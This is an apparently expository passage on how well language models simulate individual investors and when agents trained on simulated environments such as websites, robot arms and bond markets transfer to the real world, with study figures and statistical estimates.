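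A simulated market or company also needs simulated people, and language models increasingly fill this role. Some comparisons with real people are encouraging. Zeng and colleagues describe work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who based agents on two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents matched the participants' survey answers about 85% as consistently as the participants matched their own when asked again.

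Investment decisions seem to be harder to predict. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy*, followed 80 people who traded US stocks with virtual money at real prices. At each day's close, language models used a person's trading history, holdings and recent platform activity, along with market news and prices, to predict what that person would do the next day.

The most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted whether someone would trade on a given day with 79.2% accuracy. A simple rule that assumes recent activity will continue was 79.8% accurate, and always predicting no trade would have been 75.2% accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its accuracy partly by predicting few trades, and it missed about two thirds of the days on which people did trade.

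Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, predicted trading on 26.6% of days, close to the true 24.8%. But it identified only 59% of the real trading days, and about 45% of the days it picked had no trading. Comparing only overall trading frequency would have hidden almost all of this error. Generated returns can fail in much the same way, with the right volatility clustering but the wrong direction.

The models were even worse at predicting which shares people would trade. On days when a participant bought shares, the best model's list of five included at least one of the purchases 41% of the time. He et al. give two examples of how such errors can affect a portfolio. For one participant, the simulated return was within two percentage points of the real one. For another with a similar activity score, the real portfolio gained 11.0% while the simulated one lost 8.4%. They chose these cases as illustrations,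 so it's unclear how common such large differences are.

The participants noticed a similar limitation, rating the models' explanations 3.4 out of 5 for matching their general investment strategy but only 2.4 for matching their reasons for a specific decision.

A market simulator may not need to reproduce each investor accurately, because independent errors largely cancel when averaged. With 1,000 simulated investors, the average error would be about 3% as large as a typical individual error. But if one language model simulates all of them, their errors are probably related. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two investors' errors, that figure would rise to about 32%, and adding more investors would hardly reduce it. Simulated investors who all buy at the same wrong moment could produce crashes and recoveries that real investors would not.

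### When synthetic training transfers

In the successful cases, the rules are exact or nearly so, success is easy to check, and real tests are cheap enough to reveal errors quickly. Chess is the extreme case because a program that follows its rules is the real game, so ε in the simulation lemma is zero. The table compares websites and robot arms with bond markets.

| Condition | Websites | Robot arms | Bond markets |
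|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Written in software that developers can imitate | Known physics, with approximate friction and contact | Largely unknown and liable to change |
| Sign of success | The right entry in a database | The object is in the right place | Profit, which may be luck |
| Another real test | Usually minutes | Minutes | Months or years |
| Reaction of others | Some sites block automated visitors | Usually none | Traders adapt to each other |

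An agent has fewer errors to exploit when a simulator reproduces the exact rules of its environment. A copied website may have different colours or prices, but pressing "delete" still deletes the message. Bond markets have some exact rules, such as the relation between price and yield, and a generator can reproduce them. But next month's yield depends on central banks, governments and the expectations of other investors, and a generator has to estimate those relationships from a short record.

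Checkable outcomes make the training signal reliable. Awadallah and colleagues compare the website's database before and after each attempt, and a language model judges whether the changes match the task. A single attempt is usually enough to tell whether the agent did the right thing, but a single bond trade is not, because its profit or loss may be luck.

Short tests let developers find out quickly whether a simulator gives misleading results. If one robot policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 80%, detecting the difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% threshold, takes about 62 trials of each. At six minutes a trial, the time Kadian and colleagues needed, that is just over 12 hours, compared with the 25 years it takes to distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from zero.

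This noise would also limit the correlation between trading agents' Sharpe ratios on generated and real bond prices. If the agents' true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3, and three years of real trading measure each one with an independent error of 0.58, the correlation would be only about 0.46 even with a perfect generator. Raising that limit to 0.9 would take about 47 years of real trading. For robots, 45 real trials measure a success rate to within about 7 percentage points, so if the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the limit is 0.94.

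Trading agents can change the market patterns they learn, a problem most robots don't have. If agents learn from generated data that bond prices tend to rise in the last days of a month, they will buy earlier, and their purchases will make prices rise sooner or remove the pattern. A generator that was accurate when its developers fitted it could become wrong once enough agents had used what they learned. Websites change too, and Awadallah and colleagues had to update outdated tasks, but a recipe site doesn't become harder to search because many agents have learned to search it.

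Some trading tasks are closer to the favourable cases than others. An agent that must buy a fixed number of Treasury futures cheaply within an hour works under the exchange's exact matching rules, gets a measurable result every time, and can practise on many real orders in a month. An agent deciding whether to hold bonds for the next year has none of these advantages.
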